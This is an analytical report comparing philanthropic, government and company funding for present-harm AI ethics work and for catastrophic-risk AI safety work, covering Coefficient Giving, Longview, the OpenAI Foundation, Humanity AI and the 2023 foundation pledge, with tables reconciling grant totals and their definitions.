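# Funding and research effort on present AI harms and on catastrophic AI risk: what the counts show

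## What is being compared, and why do people compare it?

This report compares two kinds of research, policy and advocacy on harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Present-harm work deals with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to people's livelihoods and misinformation. Catastrophic-risk work tries to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it or somebody using it to make a weapon of mass destruction. The two fields have partly separate funders, and researchers in each mostly write papers with others in the same field. People in both say their work is short of money and staff, and some blame the other field. Grant records, government budgets, paper counts and staff surveys offer evidence on these claims, but the people who compiled them counted different things in different ways.

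### One project on each side

A 2019 audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues is a good example of work on present harms. American hospitals and insurers were using an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The audit found that the algorithm passed over many Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. It ranked people by the expected cost of their care, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites this audit beside a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

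Catastrophic-risk work includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities. LAB-Bench, for example, is a set of questions about practical laboratory biology, such as how to fix an experimental procedure that has gone wrong. Testers asked a powerful AI model these questions before its release, as one way to judge whether it could help someone cause a biological disaster. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of catastrophic-risk work, helped fund LAB-Bench and lists it among its successes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

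The audit measured something that had already happened to particular patients, so an auditor can check a claim about the size of the harm against patient records. LAB-Bench measures an ability, and someone then has to judge how likely that ability is to contribute to a disaster that has not happened. In a survey cited by Coefficient Giving, specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests, the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028. Nobody can yet check that estimate against records.

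The two kinds of work also have different histories. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace AI ethics to older work on engineering and computing ethics, and say that worries about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms drove the field until about 2020. AI safety started with a few private donors and very small institutes. One of them, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 to speed up human-level AI and turned in 2005 to countering its dangers. Campos and Schiff also stress how much the two communities share, including concern about privacy, misinformation, manipulation, lost jobs and the need for independent audits.

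### The complaint of shortage

In the same 2025 article, Coefficient Giving wrote that efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI "remain profoundly underfunded". It compared them with efforts to limit climate change, which it estimated received about $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, roughly 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. On the present-harm side, the European AI & Society Fund, which collects money from foundations and grants it to public-interest groups, wrote in *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) that the community of civil society organisations active on AI "remains small and financially precarious".

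Both statements come from funders who want other donors to join them, so each had a reason to emphasize the shortage. Neither funder was comparing its field with the other.

That comparison comes from a different complaint, which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the distraction argument. According to this argument, focusing on improbable but enormous future disasters takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Silva and Oduro similarly write that AI safety has shifted the political focus "through political and monetary influence". Some people on the catastrophic-risk side reply that the stakes are not comparable. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that the other issues won't matter once everyone is extinct. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh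 (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding, public attention and preparedness.

The claim that a field is short of money requires a figure for its total funding and some view of how large the problem is. The claim that one field is draining money from another requires funding figures over several years and a reason to think the money would otherwise have gone to the poorer field, so a single year's totals cannot settle it, however lopsided they are.

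Sometimes the dispute is over one institution's agenda. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a letter to the US Secretary of Commerce about the new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, argued that work on theoretical risks should begin with the ways AI is already hurting people.

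### Who pays and who does the work

Much of the philanthropic money for catastrophic-risk work comes from donors close to effective altruism. This movement, named by a group of Oxford academics in 2011, uses evidence and calculation to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Many of its members give great weight to the long-term future, so they prioritize threats to humanity's survival. Coefficient Giving advises donors, mainly the foundation Good Ventures. Two smaller organizations, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advise donors and make grants independently of Coefficient Giving.

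Large general-purpose US foundations, such as Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, come to AI through their interests in democracy, work, education and the arts. In 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, an initiative with a headline figure of $500 million.

Governments fund safety institutes and research grants. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Companies that build AI employ researchers on both agendas and sometimes fund outsiders. Universities pay many of the academics who write the papers, and seldom record which agenda a professor's salary supports.

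### Money, papers and people

Money is the obvious measure because it puts very different activities in the same unit. The largest gap in the funding data is company spending, since developers rarely publish what they spend on safety or fairness. Funding totals also don't show how much research was done. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a paper based only on computation can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. At those prices, the budget for one study with human subjects would pay for 200 or more computational papers.

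The same gap in cost distorts a bibliometric count, which measures research by sorting and counting publications, because two fields with equal numbers of papers may have spent very different amounts. Counting papers also leaves out work that doesn't produce them. The grants listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* include $500,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology for advocacy and legislative work, $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, and $3 million for a project that will begin by bringing communities together in public libraries. Little of that work will be presented at machine-learning conferences. Catastrophic-risk work is undercounted for a different reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that new safety research often appears first in preprints and on blogs, and they excluded blog posts from their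 collection because the posts usually lack the data needed for sorting.

Counting people includes advocates and company researchers who never publish, but it requires deciding who belongs on the list and how much of their time to count. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time. Five academics who each spend one day a week on AI audits count as five people but one FTE. Staff numbers can also stay flat while effort grows, because some research depends on expensive computing. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it encourages its grantees to plan for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries.

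All three measures count effort, but both sides complain of neglect, which means that a problem gets few resources relative to its size. Effective altruists, who have turned the idea into a formula, use it to help judge how much an extra dollar or person would add. Suppose two diseases each kill 10,000 people a year, and ten teams study one while a hundred study the other. A new team would probably find more untouched questions by studying the first disease. The example works only because the two diseases are equally deadly. Counts of dollars, papers or people don't measure the size of a problem, and the two communities disagree about how large the problems with AI are.

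### Making sums of money comparable

A pledge is money promised, often over several years. A disbursement is money that a recipient has received. After making a pledge, a funder still has to decide on a grant and award it before paying out the money, which can take a long time. Humanity AI's founders announced their $500 million pledge in 2025. In May 2026 its pooled fund, to which the member foundations contribute, announced more than $18 million in grants, of which it had awarded $8 million. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, and Humanity AI (2026) did not invite applications for it until 10 September.

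The pooled fund is only part of the pledge. Members also make aligned grants, which a foundation awards on its own and counts towards the joint total. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announces a batch of these.

Regranting, which means passing on money received from another funder, can also inflate totals by counting the same money twice. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund and the fund gives $9 million of it to research groups, a list that includes both shows $19 million, although only $10 million entered the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field, says that some money may appear in more than one row of its tables, but that this probably doesn't change the overall picture much.

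Published totals also cover different lengths of time. The $500 million in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* covers five years. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025 alone, across technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* gives a running total of €13.6 million awarded since 2020. Comparing the three requires converting each to a yearly amount.

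| Funder | Published figure | What it counts | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Pledge over five years, from 2025 | $100 million |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Grants committed in 2025 | $351 million |
| European AI & Society Fund | €13.6 million | Grants awarded since 2020 | €2.3–2.7 million |

Humanity AI's published figure is the largest of the three, but per year it is less than a third of Coefficient Giving's. The European range depends on whether the running total covers five years or six. In *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026), the European fund reports distributing €2.4 million in 2025 (about $2.7 million at that year's average exchange rate). This amount is within the range.

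The last column is still rough. It assumes that Humanity AI's members will spend evenly over five years, which new initiatives seldom do. Coefficient Giving's figure counts commitments, and some of its grants run for two or three years, so its grantees did not receive $351 million in 2025. The choice of year also matters a great deal, since Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The three funders were chosen because their figures come in three different forms, and their combined funding is not the total for either agenda.

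### What "AI safety" and "AI ethics" cover

Many counts use the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics", which researchers and funders apply to themselves. These labels are a poor match for catastrophic-risk work and present-harm work respectively. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. Journalists and officials have broadened the term further. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* described it as coming to cover nearly every possible drawback of software, and noted that the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

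Researchers who count papers therefore have to decide for themselves which papers belong to each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted the proceedings of two conferences as AI ethics. For AI safety, they combined an earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. So they defined ethics by where papers were published and safety largely by who wrote them. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the results. Silva and Oduro had language models sort papers by written definitions, and they reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems. They call such definitions "a design choice" and say theirs is narrower than others in use.

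A paper on making an image classifier handle blurred photographs could well count as safety for Roytburg and Miller, whose category includes robustness. Silva and Oduro would classify it as reliability, which they place outside both fields. For Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, its classification could depend on who wrote it.

Grants raise the same problem. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 US nonprofits that are exploring how AI can help the people they serve. Campos and Schiff would class most of this as AI being a tool for charities rather than a problem that charities work on, although some recipients may well question how AI affects their communities. Counting the whole sum as present-harm work would add about three times what the European AI & Society Fund reports having awarded since 2020.

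## How much do philanthropists spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk?

Nobody keeps official accounts for this field, so every published total comes from somebody adding up grants. They have to list the funders, find what each gave in a given year, exclude grants for other purposes, and subtract any money that one listed funder passed to another. Each step involves a choice, and the choices matter more as the sums grow. They change the total by around $100 million for 2024 and by several hundred million for 2026.

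### McAleese's count for 2024

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) is a useful example because it defines what it counts, goes through the grants and explains what it leaves out. A January 2025 update added grants from 2024. McAleese counted research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as threats to humanity's survival. The count excludes what McAleese calls near-term concerns, including effects on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so it includes very little work on present harms.

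Most of the data came from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and several smaller funds. Some of these funds also support other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave away $19.9 million in 2024, of which McAleese counted $13.2 million as AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers and new projects, got about half of its money from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice.

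| Source of money | AI safety funding in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million |
| Other | $1 million |
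| Total | $111.2 million |

The National Science Foundation is a government agency, and OpenAI's grants were company money. Without those two rows, the total is about $91 million. The National Science Foundation row may still include some donor money, because Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the $20 million that the agency planned to spend on this programme over 2023 and 2024.

The AI Safety Fund also mixes company and philanthropic money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists backers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Adding the fund's grants to everything that Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences gave away would therefore count some dollars twice.

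A reader of McAleese's post made another table, which totaled $189 million for the same year. It included $30 million for AI companies' safety teams and $20 million for a UK government task force, neither of which is philanthropy. It also listed $30 million instead of $5 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These three differences add up to $75 million, nearly the whole gap between the tables.

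The reader and McAleese disagree about the Future of Life Institute's spending because the reader inferred it from the institute's assets. The institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, and the reader guessed that it could turn about $300 million of this into cash and spend it evenly over ten years. McAleese instead looked at the grant programmes that the institute announced in 2024.

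Coefficient Giving's own figure for its 2024 funding, $168 million, is more than two and a half times what McAleese counted for it. Part of the difference is probably timing, since McAleese could only count grants published by January 2025. Coefficient Giving may also use a broader category. Putting its own figure into McAleese's table raises the 2024 total to about $216 million, or $196 million without the government and company rows.

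Even the higher total is well below what Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies. Its ratio of about 20 to 1 would mean that donors gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving did not publish the total behind the ratio. It may have counted policy work and donors missing from McAleese's table, but it is hard to see who could have supplied another $250 million or more. On the corrected total, climate philanthropy was roughly 40 to 75 times larger, so Coefficient Giving may have understated the gap when it complained of a shortage.

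### Earlier estimates

McAleese also collected several older figures. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated 2017 spending on AI safety at about $9 million. The careers organization 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate effective altruists' 2019 spending at about $40 million. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

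These estimates show that the field was tiny, but they are a poor guide to how spending changed over time. The 2019 figure covers one community's money, while Ord's range is so wide that it is consistent with either a sharp fall or modest growth from the year before. Open Philanthropy also recorded multi-year grants in the year it made them, such as $11 million in 2021 for five years of work at a research centre. McAleese's own series of grants, which excludes company spending and most academic spending, rose by about $13 million a year on average.

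### Funder by funder, 2025 and 2026

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders, with estimates for 2025, 2026 or both. The estimates total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals need checking against what the funders have published.

Coefficient Giving was by far the largest funder in both 2025 and 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025. A few very large grants explain much of the growth, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

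Large multi-year grants also widen the gap between commitments and spending. In 2026 grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 commitments, but if the payments were even, the groups would receive about $58 million a year.

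The *Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $400 million, not $351 million. Its compiler added up 226 published grants from two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally, so the total may include some grants that have little to do with AI. On the other hand, Coefficient Giving's description of the $351 million doesn't mention AI policy, which it also funds. The compiler didn't know the value of its unpublished grants, so even $400 million may be too low. Neither figure includes Coefficient Giving's separate biosecurity programme, which committed $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in about the first eight months of 2026. Some of that work would help against a pathogen designed with AI.

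Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The *Bulletin* estimates $350 million for 2026, based only on a counter on Longview's website that showed $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The estimate doubles that $177 million rise to cover the full year.

That doubling is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The rise could have come from a few donors who made unusually large gifts in the spring and won't repeat them in the autumn.

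The starting point is also doubtful. The website total goes back to 2018, so subtracting $60 million for 2025 leaves only $29 million for all the earlier years. If Longview directed $20–30 million in 2024, little or nothing remains for 2018 to 2023. This is possible, since Longview was small then, but the website may have lagged behind the grants, in which case some of the rise recorded in 2026 belongs to 2025.

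Longview's total may also overlap with Coefficient Giving's. McAleese left Longview out of the 2024 count partly because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving refers donors to Longview's funds. Nobody has published how much of Longview's $177 million also appears in another funder's total.

**The OpenAI Foundation**, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, is the newest large funder and the hardest to classify. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, based on a tax filing, that the foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of those assets. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations in December.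 The *Bulletin*'s entry of zero for AI safety in 2025 is therefore about right.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

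Much of this money is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April and $50 million for community nonprofits in October. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. These three announcements alone total about $275 million.

The relevant part is the AI resilience programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote in mid-2026 that the foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in grants to address engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The *Bulletin*'s compiler treated the $130 million as grants already made and estimated $250 million for the full year.

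The *Bulletin* counts all of that $250 million as AI safety, although research on how chatbots affect children is present-harm work and protecting hospitals from hackers could belong to either agenda. As an illustration, if the foundation divided the $130 million equally among its four areas, only about $33 million would go to model safety. At the start of October, Zaremba's essay was still the latest news about the programme on the OpenAI Foundation's home page.

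The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2025 round to total $34.9 million, all from Jaan Tallinn (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). When the 89 recommended organizations are sorted by the work they do, about $28–31 million goes to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity and various other causes.

For 2026 the fund planned to give $20–40 million, and the *Bulletin*'s estimate of $30 million is the midpoint of that range. But the fund set aside $6–12 million of this for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That leaves $14–28 million for its main round, which isn't only for AI. The fund planned to start announcing its recommendations in September, after the *Bulletin* appeared.

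**Macroscopic**, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and said in a job advertisement that it planned to donate $100 million in 2026. Some of that may go to its other interests, which include animal welfare and democracy. **Schmidt Sciences** gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The *Bulletin*'s figure of $20 million for 2026 is a guess, because the foundation had not published the total for its latest call for proposals.

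The remaining five funders in the *Bulletin* are small, and several pass on other people's money. Lightcone Commons, for example, expected to give $20 million in its first round, using money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving's main donor), the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, an open platform for funding projects.

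The estimates for some of these funders are rough. The *Bulletin* estimates $10 million a year for the Tactical Opportunities Fund because the fund raised $30 million over three years, and nobody has reported how much it spent. The five funders together account for about $43 million in 2026, roughly 2% of the *Bulletin*'s total, so double counting among them makes little difference, as the compiler argued. An overlap between Longview and Coefficient Giving could be much larger.

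### One couple's money

Coefficient Giving's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given to all causes.

In McAleese's 2024 table, Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of the total, or 70% excluding the government and company rows. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's share was probably between 70% and 85%, depending on which grants and funders are counted. The couple's own share was somewhat lower, because Coefficient Giving also directs other donors' money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025.

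The dependence has continued into 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the other big funders had also been in the field for years before AI drew mass attention.

Having one dominant donor affects which groups get money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it sometimes finds good opportunities that Good Ventures declines, and suggested that some conservative policy groups might be a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many grantees also want most of their funding to come from sources other than Good Ventures. A dollar from a new donor can let these groups accept another dollar from Good Ventures, so a shortage of other donors can hold down total funding.

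The field has already lost one major donor, the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders launched in February 2022. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August of that year, including $5 million to a group building an AI research assistant and $1.5 million to a mathematician at Cornell. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's published AI safety grants for all of 2023 came to about $46 million.

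FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, so McAleese counted no grants made after the start of August. The $32 million total could still be too high, because the fund may not have paid every grant it announced.

Giving by donors that are still active can also vary widely from year to year. By McAleese's figures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024.

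### Forecasts of new money

Several people have tried to estimate how much more money will come from the owners of AI companies. The best-known figure, reported by Smith, is from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic has since filed to go public.

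Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that spending a tenth of those assets each year would mean about $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That sum is for every cause, including global health. The summary of *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also mentions $40 billion a year, which a quick reader could mistake for money for AI safety. Asked how large Coefficient Giving itself would become, Berger said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

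*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much money would be left for AI safety in a strict sense. Its model starts with the assets, then applies assumptions about when owners can sell their shares, how much they will give each year and what fraction of their giving will go to AI safety. In the central scenario, yearly funding is $0.41 billion in 2027, jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays nearly flat until 2035.

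Almost all of the jump depends on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The model values the foundation's assets at $221.5 billion and puts its giving to AI safety at $3.17 billion a year, or about 1.4% of those assets. It values the founders' wealth at $78.3 billion and puts their giving at $3.68 billion a year, or about 4.7%. Changing the model's figure for the founders' combined ownership of Anthropic by one percentage point changes the annual result by about $326 million.

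PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, which is fair. The founders' pledges to give away their wealth are not legally binding, and the model assumes that the OpenAI Foundation will direct a large fraction of its giving to AI safety, although it has so far spread its money across several causes. The jump comes in 2028 only because the model assumes that both groups of shares become saleable then. The annual $3.17 billion is about 24 times the $130 million that Zaremba described for the whole resilience programme.

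The model also starts too low, with $220 million of AI safety funding in 2025, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. The model's 2027 figure is less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A stricter definition may explain some of the gap. Measured from $500 million, the predicted $6.84 billion would be a rise of about 14 times, not the 31 times PierreChuzeville reports.

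Some of the 2026 increase in spending is preparation for donations that may never arrive. Coefficient Giving says it is growing its grantees now partly so that they can use a possible wave of donations later. People disagree about whether the field could spend billions well.

### A range for each year

The table below gives a low and a high figure for each funder, in millions of dollars committed. The high figures are the *Bulletin*'s. The low figures use Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025, include only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million, and count Longview and the small funds as zero, on the assumption that all their money is already counted elsewhere. For 2026, they also use the low end of the range for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and repeat the 2025 amounts for Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences.

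| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351–400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 0–60 | 0–350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 33–250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30–100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29–35 | 14–30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10–20 |
| Five smaller funds | 0–19 | 0–43 |
| Total | 420–554 | 1,087–1,793 |

A reasonable range is therefore $420–550 million for 2025 and $1.1–1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is uncertain mainly because it is unclear whether Longview's $60 million was new money and which of Coefficient Giving's grants to include. I expect the true 2025 figure to be in the upper half of the range, since Longview's money probably didn't all come from other funders on the list.

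The low and high totals for 2026 differ by $700 million, and Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for about $570 million of that difference. The range would narrow if Longview published its grants by year and original donor and the OpenAI Foundation listed its resilience grants. The true total could exceed the high one, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion, some of its grants are unpublished, and the *Bulletin*'s table has no row for the Future of Life Institute or for individuals who give directly.

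## What have the foundation coalitions of 2023 and 2025 pledged and paid?

Nobody seems to have compiled a funder-by-funder table for present-harm work like those for catastrophic risk. The largest published figures for present-harm work are two joint pledges by groups of US foundations, one of more than $200 million in November 2023 and one of $500 million in October 2025. Both pledges are hard to trace to grants because the foundations give most of the money separately and neither pledge came with a list of recipients and amounts.

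### Foundation money before the pledges

Foundations had been funding work on AI ethics for years. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative with $26 million given between 2017 and 2022 by the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group of organizations. In 2021 the Kavli Foundation committed $1.5 million over five years to each of two centres for scientific ethics, at Berkeley and Cambridge, with AI as one of their priorities. In May 2023 Knight announced $30 million for a technology ethics institute at Georgetown. Groups led by well-known critics of the industry also received grants, including $3.7 million from five funders to start Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 and at least $1.9 million for Joy Buolamwini's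 Algorithmic Justice League. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) lists all these grants, which add up to about $65 million. It also puts foundations' commitments to ethical AI at hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that may include some of the programmes it describes for using AI in science and charity.

### The November 2023 pledge

Vice President Kamala Harris visited Britain in November 2023 for a global summit on AI safety. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists a commitment by ten foundations of more than $200 million towards priorities she had set out. The ten were the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

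Harris's framework had five priorities:

- protecting democracy and people's rights
- using AI to innovate in the public interest
- helping workers through the changes that AI brings
- making AI models and companies more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules on AI

Most of this is present-harm work, but the second priority is largely about putting AI to good use. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* includes redesigning computer science education and helping policymakers use AI among its examples for that priority. Some of the $200 million would therefore fall outside present-harm work even if the foundations paid it in full.

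The foundations did not say how much each would give, how they would divide the money among the priorities, or over what period they would spend it. Mozilla (2023) gave the closest indication of a period, writing that the ten would focus their grants on the five areas "in the coming years". Any yearly figure therefore requires guessing the period. The pledge would come to about $67 million a year over three years, or $40 million a year over five.

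In their announcement, the foundations promised to align their grantmaking and coordinate new actions, and did not mention a common fund. Press coverage made the pledge look more like a single fund than it was. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed it among notable new grant awards.

At least part of the money was not new. The foundations presented their examples as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Devex) reported that members had already begun distributing grants. The clearest case is Heising-Simons, which joined through its technology and society fund. That fund had already awarded over $3 million in 2023, according to *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and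 Perkins, 2023). Its recipients included DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both already had grants from other coalition members.

Split equally, the pledge would be $20 million per foundation. At about $3 million a year, Heising-Simons would need more than six years to give that much, so either richer members such as Ford and MacArthur pledged most of the total or the foundations planned to pay it over a long period.

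Heising-Simons also announced over $3.1 million for technology and society organizations in June 2024. The two sums come to about $6 million, or 3% of the pledge, and the 2024 awards may not have been part of it. Other members have made AI grants since 2023, but without a shared list it is unclear which of them belong to the pledge. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to work on reducing risks from AI. If Packard counts these grants towards the coalition's total, the total also includes some money for AI safety.

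The $200 million most likely included both grants the foundations had already made or planned and an unknown amount of extra money. It is good evidence that these foundations cared about AI's harms in 2023, but weak evidence of how much their spending rose.

### Humanity AI

Unlike the 2023 pledge, the 2025 pledge covers a stated period. The ten foundations that launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Six of them had also joined the 2023 pledge: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. The other four 2023 funders, Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and the Wallace Global Fund, were not among the founders of Humanity AI.

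Adding the two pledges to get $700 million could count the same money twice. The 2023 pledge has no end date, so Ford could count a grant it makes in 2026 towards both.

Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Members need to make grants in only one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). A foundation that cares only about the arts can therefore take part without funding any work on discrimination or surveillance. The MacArthur Foundation illustrates "security" with driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are present harms, while Coefficient Giving uses the same word for part of its catastrophic-risk portfolio.

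Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, runs the pooled fund. The members' aligned grants are the hardest part of the pledge to check. An aligned grant increases total spending on AI only if the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on something else. Before the pooled fund had made any grants, an Associated Press report on the launch (Marietta Times, 2025) named several grantees, including the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and a Howard University law school project on AI and civil rights. MacArthur's president said the foundation was increasing an existing grant to the Pulitzer Center. Only the increase in such a grant is new money, but the whole grant can count towards the pledge.

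MacArthur has published the most useful list of aligned grants, a batch of eight worth $10 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Policy advice on how AI is changing society |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | International dialogue on AI and geopolitics |
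| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | Journalism on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research on AI and the economy |
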